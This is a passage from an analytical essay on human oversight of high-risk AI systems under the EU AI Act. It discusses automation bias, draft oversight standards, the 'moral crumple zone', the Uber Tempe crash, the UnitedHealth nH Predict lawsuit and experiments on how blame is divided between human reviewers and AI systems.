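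The guideline's list of documents is weaker still. For forced errors, it includes the provider's manuals describing the function but not the deployer's analysis of how staff responded. An authority that asked only for the listed documents would learn that the test exists but not whether staff passed it. Elsewhere, AESIA recommends recording both the system's proposal and the person's final decision. An authority could use those records to calculate how often reviewers agree with the system, but not how often they should have disagreed.

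The guideline also says that point (b) is meant to make people aware that final responsibility lies with those who interact with the system. The Act doesn't say that, and the duty in point (b) falls on the provider.

### The standards under development

Harmonised standards could settle many of these details. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing these technical standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. Once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

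CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* was originally going to cover human oversight, logging and transparency together, and the AESIA guideline still refers to that combined document. The first part now covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to a third part, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute published a draft of the third part on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October, so it could still change.

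The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a clause headed "Awareness of automation bias", then one headed "Testing for automation bias". The second heading suggests that the drafters, like Laux and Ruschemeier, do not think informing people is enough. But the next clause, on interpreting outputs, begins on page 21, as both of these do, so the two together take up less than a page. That leaves little room for a test procedure with sample sizes and pass marks. No heading mentions situation awareness, SAGAT or any other awareness measure. The only heading on reviewers' competency is in the part on remote biometric identification.

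The standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft. It includes clauses on oversight measures that deployers carry out, but a provider can't use it to change a bank's targets. If the final version lets providers choose an easy test for automation bias, the presumption of conformity would protect them, and an authority would have to show that the system falls short despite meeting the standard.

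Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. They think that testing each oversight arrangement empirically could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will require anything so expensive for every high-risk system. They suggest instead a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. A reference to current research would stay up to date, but providers would not know which findings to follow when studies disagree. The standard could reduce this uncertainty by setting a minimum test and requiring providers to choose remedies based on current research.

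In June 2026, a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, was in the last stages before publication. Its summary describes advice on human control and monitoring for all types of organisation, throughout a system's life cycle, with no mention of an awareness measure. Because the document is guidance and not a harmonised standard, following it does not give a provider a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

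### Why a human reviewer doesn't exempt the system

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a provider could not avoid these duties by arguing that its system only advises a person who makes the decision. As Data Protection Report explains, the guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it doesn't change what the system is for. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June.

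The Act exempts some Annex III systems, for example those that perform only a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exemption because the provider decides whether it applies, without prior review by an authority. They point out that a system meant only to support a human decision may still influence that decision through automation bias. The draft guidelines give the exemption a narrow scope, and a provider that relies on it has to document its reasons and register the system. A system that profiles people can't qualify, which probably rules out any system that scores individual loan applicants.

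The reviewer's signature on every file doesn't prove that she oversees the system either. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person whose approval the process needs from one who can step in to correct a process that would otherwise run without her. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. They argue that human oversight in the legal sense requires the second position and the ability to intervene effectively. The credit reviewer is a gate when she accepts or overrules a recommendation and a switch when she notices the failed feed and stops the queue. AESIA, by contrast, treats approval of each action as a form of oversight and usually recommends it for high-risk systems. If Baum and Laux are right, a log with her approval on every file shows that she acted as a gate but is little evidence of whether she also acted as a switch.

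Data protection law may give an authority another way to act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, on a German credit agency's scores, the Court of Justice considered whether the final decision on a loan depended decisively on the automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could comply with both oversight articles of the AI Act and still make automated decisions in this sense, even if its reviewers have formal power to disagree and know about automation bias. Comparing decisions made with and without the score would be better evidence of this than a high rate of agreement, since reviewers may agree with the score because it is right. The authority would not need to establish what the reviewer was aware of.

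## Whether awareness records would shift blame to reviewers

An authority may be able to enforce the AI Act without finding out what the credit reviewer was aware of, and it cannot fine her as an employee. But her employer, an applicant's lawyer or a prosecutor may ask why she accepted several hundred wrong refusals. If the bank has tested or recorded her awareness, they will want to see the results.

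### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named the way people may wrongly hold a human responsible for an automated system that was largely outside that person's control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator. This can happen without anyone intending to make the operator a scapegoat.

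Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* summarises one of Elish's cases, Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. A faulty device caused the autopilot to disconnect. The fault was already on record, and Air France was replacing the device on other aircraft. The pilots, suddenly in control, made a series of errors and stalled the plane. Elish found that the public and the official report put most of the blame on the pilots and treated the mechanical fault as an afterthought.

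The pilots did make fatal errors, so some of the blame was fair. Elish objects to how much of the blame they received, because the designers, engineers and manufacturers of such systems often have at least as much control over what happens as the operator. Avery finds the idea compelling but calls the evidence anecdotal. He also points out that a company has an obvious motive to protect its system, whereas a juror has none.

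### How a record could move the blame

The simplest record is a certificate. If the reviewer passed her awareness test in March, the bank can say that she should have noticed the failed feed in June. Awareness scores predict performance too weakly to support that claim. A pass also barely distinguishes her from the other reviewers on duty, because a careful bank removes anyone who fails the test from the desk. After a feed fails, the bank can therefore produce a pass for nearly anyone who was on duty.

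A duty to be aware, by contrast, makes a reviewer's ignorance look like negligence. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin discusses this problem using the Learned Hand formula, a common test in American negligence law. Under this test, a person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

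Suppose the income feed has a one in ten chance each year of failing and costing applicants €500,000, so that P × L is €50,000. Marking empty fields in red would cost €10,000, so leaving out the marking is negligent. Having reviewers spend three more minutes on each of 60,000 files would take 3,000 hours, or €90,000 at €30 an hour, so leaving that out is not negligent. After a failure, however, people easily forget that it was unlikely. If they treat P as 1, P × L rises to €500,000, and leaving out the extra three minutes would seem negligent too.

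Htin warns that courts may fall back on this kind of hindsight when nobody has defined what a reasonable overseer should do. A job description that requires awareness "at all times" would increase that risk because it ignores the burden of staying aware. Htin also argues that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform is requiring a breach of duty. This argument fits such a job description better than it fits Article 14, which puts the duty on the provider.

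Logs of her gaze or her answers to probes could also become evidence. Suppose she is asked on screen at 2.10 pm whether the income data look normal. If she answers yes, the log shows that she was wrong half an hour before the bank sent out the refusals. If she answers no and carries on, it shows that she knew something was wrong, which could turn an accusation of carelessness into one of recklessness. The correct answer may therefore do her more harm in court, even if she carried on because her manager told her to.

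Gaze data could lead to a similar mistake. People can look at something without understanding it, as the pilots in Sarter's autopilot experiment showed. But if an eye tracker showed that she looked at the income field for half a second, a lawyer could argue that she saw the zero and ignored it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

A recording of an operator's attention played a large part in the best-known case of this kind. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with an automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that it was evening and that she was outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the system. Avery describes a video in which Vasquez looks down, then suddenly looks up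 and gasps. According to Htin, she had been streaming the television show *The Voice*.

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept reclassifying her, according to TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system never recognised her as a jaywalking pedestrian and that Uber had not designed its braking to avoid an imminent collision. The car's automatic brakes were also off, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019).

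The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of adequate measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

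People disagreed about whom the board had blamed in these findings. ISHN thought it had mostly blamed Uber. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company. Visual Expert, a human factors website, objected that the board had accepted the evidence on complacency but still named only the operator's failure as the probable cause.

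Prosecutors charged only the operator. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

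This only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez could have put her phone away, so she had more control over the outcome than a credit reviewer whose screen shows a blank as zero. But Uber had decided how the car would brake, how to supervise its operators and what to do about complacency, and no criminal court punished anyone for those decisions.

The NTSB also found that Uber could review recordings of its operators after their trips but rarely did so. Regular reviews might have revealed operators' phone use in time for the company to stop it. A bank that stored gaze data and looked at them only after a failure would have evidence against its reviewer, but the data would not have helped the applicants. The bank's failure to review the data would also count against it, as ineffective oversight counted against Uber.

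### UnitedHealth and its human reviewers

An organisation can also use its reviewers as a defence without accusing them of anything. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a class action that families of deceased patients filed against the US health insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied post-hospital care that physicians had approved. They also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing.

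UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says that it used nH Predict only as a clinical guide and that human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. The case was still under way in April 2026, when Killoran and Park published their article.

UnitedHealth's denial may be true. And if the alleged error rate comes from denials that patients overturned on appeal, it describes only a small group with unusually strong cases. But if human reviewers made every decision, as UnitedHealth says, they also made any wrong ones, even if the tool's estimate largely determined what they decided.

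Awareness certificates would strengthen this kind of defence. The bank could say that its reviewers made all the credit decisions and that tests had shown they understood the system. But a test score can't show whether the reviewers would have decided differently without the recommendation.

Organisations can also shift blame to the machine. Killoran and Park warn of institutions that say "the algorithm made the decision" and so hide the people who chose and deployed it. Legal rules affect whether an organisation benefits more from blaming a person or the machine. Wilson, Swana and colleagues note in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. They see this as an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without saying what that human did.

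### Whether outsiders would blame the reviewer

The bank's version of events would matter less if jurors and the public, who have no system to protect, rejected it. Avery tested this on US residents eligible for jury service. In his main driving study, 30 people read 16 accident reports in which a car's AI told the driver to take over before a crash, and rated who was at fault from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI).

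The average was 12.5, and none of the 16 reports averaged 28 or more. Naming the AI's developers or the company that created it, instead of the AI, made little difference. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, with separate groups of 30 people. In another variant, 35 people gave similar answers whether the question was about fault, proximate cause, blame or legal liability.

These numbers probably exaggerate the bias. In some of the reports, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, so blaming the driver was reasonable. Avery also didn't run a version in which one human driver handed over to another, so the study can't show how much of the blame was due to the machine's involvement.

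His bail study did compare an AI adviser with a human one, and its scenario is closer to the credit desk. A judge follows an adviser's recommendation and sets bail at $40,000, when about $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant stays in jail until the charges are dropped, and auditors later suspect racial bias. Sixty-five people read that the adviser was an AI, and another 65 read that it was a human expert. They rated fault on the same kind of scale, from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), and the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human. Participants therefore assigned the judge about nine points more of the fault when the adviser was an AI.

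Participants also rated the AI much lower on moral capacity than the judge or the human expert, and they tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher. Avery suggests that people look for someone capable of moral wrongdoing and find only the human operator. The correlation fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found an effect of similar size in four online experiments about bank loans. Participants read that a team of two had made a mistake, without learning which member caused it. The team was either an employee and an AI system or two employees. Participants then divided responsibility on a scale where 100 meant that all of it belonged to one particular human, either the participant or an employee in the story:

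| Mistake and person judged | People in the experiment | Paired with an AI | Paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending, the participant | 302 | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified financial information, another employee | 602, shared with the next row | About 65 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers, another employee | 602, shared with the previous row | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans too large to repay, the participant | 296 | 58.9 | 48.5 |
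| Discriminatory lending, another employee | 601, shared with the next row | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discriminatory lending, the participant | 601, shared with the previous row | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human took roughly 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI. But in the first experiment, participants still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments (publicly commit to their analysis in advance), but the effect appeared in all four.

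Perceived autonomy seems to explain part of the effect. In the second experiment, participants saw the human as much freer to choose than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect. A certificate could plausibly strengthen that impression by presenting the reviewer as an expert with discretion, while evidence that she had 90 seconds per file could weaken it. Neither experiment tested such evidence.

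Reviewers may also feel responsible when they have very little choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Depending on their group, participants could select any of the six actions on the screen, or a support system greyed out all but four, two or one. They could also reject all the actions. In the final situation every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility.

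Only the group with one option felt less responsible than the others. These participants also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, although the system had ruled out four actions for them. Participants refused to choose any action in fewer than 2 per cent of all decisions.

The credit reviewer has two buttons, "accept" and "overrule". If she reacts like the drone overseers, she will feel responsible for a wrong refusal even when nothing on the screen was a reason to overrule it, and she might say so to an investigator. But Faas and colleagues measured people's own sense of responsibility after a simulated crash, and others may judge an overseer differently from how she judges herself.

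*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which 628 participants judged harmful outcomes that a human and a machine had both contributed to, in driving, medicine and military operations. Participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm. The effect was the same for humans and machines, so the studies found no special bias against humans. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

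The different designs may explain the different results. In those scenarios the human and the machine acted independently, whereas Avery's judge had the final say over the AI's recommendation. Meier and colleagues also told participants which party had broken a norm, while the loan experiments did not specify what caused the mistake. The credit reviewer supervises the system, so the results from Avery and from Nyilasy and colleagues are probably the better guide when the facts are unclear.

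An awareness record could make the facts look clearer, and the findings of Meier and colleagues would then matter. If the accepted norm is that a reviewer must stay aware, a wrong answer to a probe shows that she violated it, and blaming her takes blame off the system. If the norm is that a provider must mark missing data, a picture of the screen shows that the provider violated it. Who is blamed therefore largely depends on which norm the bank, regulator or court chose beforehand.

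None of these experiments showed participants an awareness score. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Mock jurors could read about the failed feed and be told that the reviewer had passed her awareness test, that she had failed it, or that the bank had no test. Half of each group would also be told that her screen had shown missing incomes as zeros. If a pass increased her share of the blame even among jurors who knew about the screen, that would support the worry about certificates.

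### When a record clears the reviewer

Evidence about the limits of awareness can also help her. Avery repeated the AI version of the bail study with 80 people and told half of them about research on how handoffs disadvantage the person who takes over. The average rose from 38.3, again closer to the judge, among people who weren't told to 49.4, almost an equal split, among those who were.

The information stated clearly that such handoffs set people up for failure, and a court might not let a lawyer word it that strongly. Responses also varied more among those who received it, perhaps because some of them blamed the judge even more. Still, the result suggests that jurors may change their minds when someone explains why the human was likely to fail.

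The credit reviewer could cite more specific evidence. Suppose the bank had tested 20 of its reviewers on the same screen and only two had noticed a failed feed. Allowing for chance, the true share who would notice is probably between 1 and 32 per cent. She could then argue that most competent reviewers would have missed it too. The log might also show that she had to clear forty files an hour. If checking an income against a payslip takes three minutes, she could have checked at most half of the incomes, even if she had done nothing else.

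This evidence is about the screen and the workload. Unlike her own score of 85 per cent, it shows what a competent person in her position would have known, which is hard to judge in hindsight. Group results can also count against her. If 18 of the 20 had noticed the failed feed, she would have to explain why she didn't. That seems fair, since someone who watches television while supervising a car should not escape blame just because nobody looked at the recordings.

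The bank, however, holds the evidence. It can easily find the certificate in the reviewer's personnel file, but it has less reason to look for an old usability test that shows its screen was at fault. Avery expects capable lawyers to obtain a system's data logs, though he is unsure whether this leads to fairer outcomes. A reviewer facing a disciplinary hearing may have no lawyer. A rule that lets the bank keep awareness scores should therefore also require it to keep the group results, the version of the screen and the number of files per hour, and to give the reviewer all of these if it relies on her score.

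### Safeguards and their limits

The safest way to use awareness tests is to score the design by publishing how many reviewers noticed each fault, without naming the reviewers. The results could still show that a screen hides missing data, but there would be no individual scores to use against reviewers.

Reviewers are harder to keep anonymous in a small bank. If three reviewers average 70 per cent and two of them tell each other that they scored 85 and 80, they can work out that the third scored 45. The bank could avoid this by having an outside researcher test its reviewers together with those of other banks. It should also decide in advance when the researcher will delete the individual answers, because deleting them after a complaint would look like destroying evidence.

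Aviation has a stronger form of protection. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers and other staff to report events that endanger safety. Authorities and organisations may not use the information in these reports to attribute blame or liability. Employers may not penalise staff for what a report contains, whether the staff wrote it or are mentioned in it. These rules are meant to keep people reporting, since a pilot who expects punishment for admitting a mistake will probably keep quiet.

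A similar rule for AI oversight could protect a reviewer who tells the bank that she has accepted thirty refusals without noticing the zeros. The bank would learn of the fault early and could not dismiss her because of her report. The rule could also cover her answers in awareness tests, so she would have less reason to treat them as an exam. The AI Act contains no such protection for awareness data, so for now a bank would have to promise it in a contract or an agreement with staff representatives.

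The aviation rule does not protect wilful misconduct, or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. A similar exception would probably deny protection to an operator who streamed a show while supervising a test car, but still protect a reviewer who overlooked a zero. Somebody would still have to decide how serious the lapse was in cases between these two, such as that of the Canadian skipper who copied out logbooks while the vessel was on autopilot.

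The regulation also does not override national criminal law. A prosecutor may be able to obtain a report despite the ban on using it for blame, and can often prove the same facts without it. In Tempe, the phone's streaming history would have been evidence even if nobody had filmed the operator. At the bank, the system's log would still record that the reviewer accepted each file after four seconds. A promise by the bank binds even fewer people. A refused applicant who sues has not agreed to it, and a court can order the bank to hand over its records.

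Some data are therefore better not stored. A credit system could work like the distraction warnings in cars, warning the reviewer after a run of very fast acceptances and then discarding the count. The bank would still have to keep the time stamps in its logs, and it would lose the record of warnings that might have shown how tired she was.

Htin would instead have courts find a bank negligent if it put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the work around what people can do. For example, the bank could train reviewers on realistic failures and make them record their own reasoning before they see a score. If the system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard.

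This would make the bank and the provider answer for their own choices before anyone examined the reviewer's state of mind. But it could give them a new reason to collect certificates as proof that they had trained her well. A court could limit that incentive by accepting the training records as evidence of what the bank did, but not of what the reviewer noticed on the day the feed failed.
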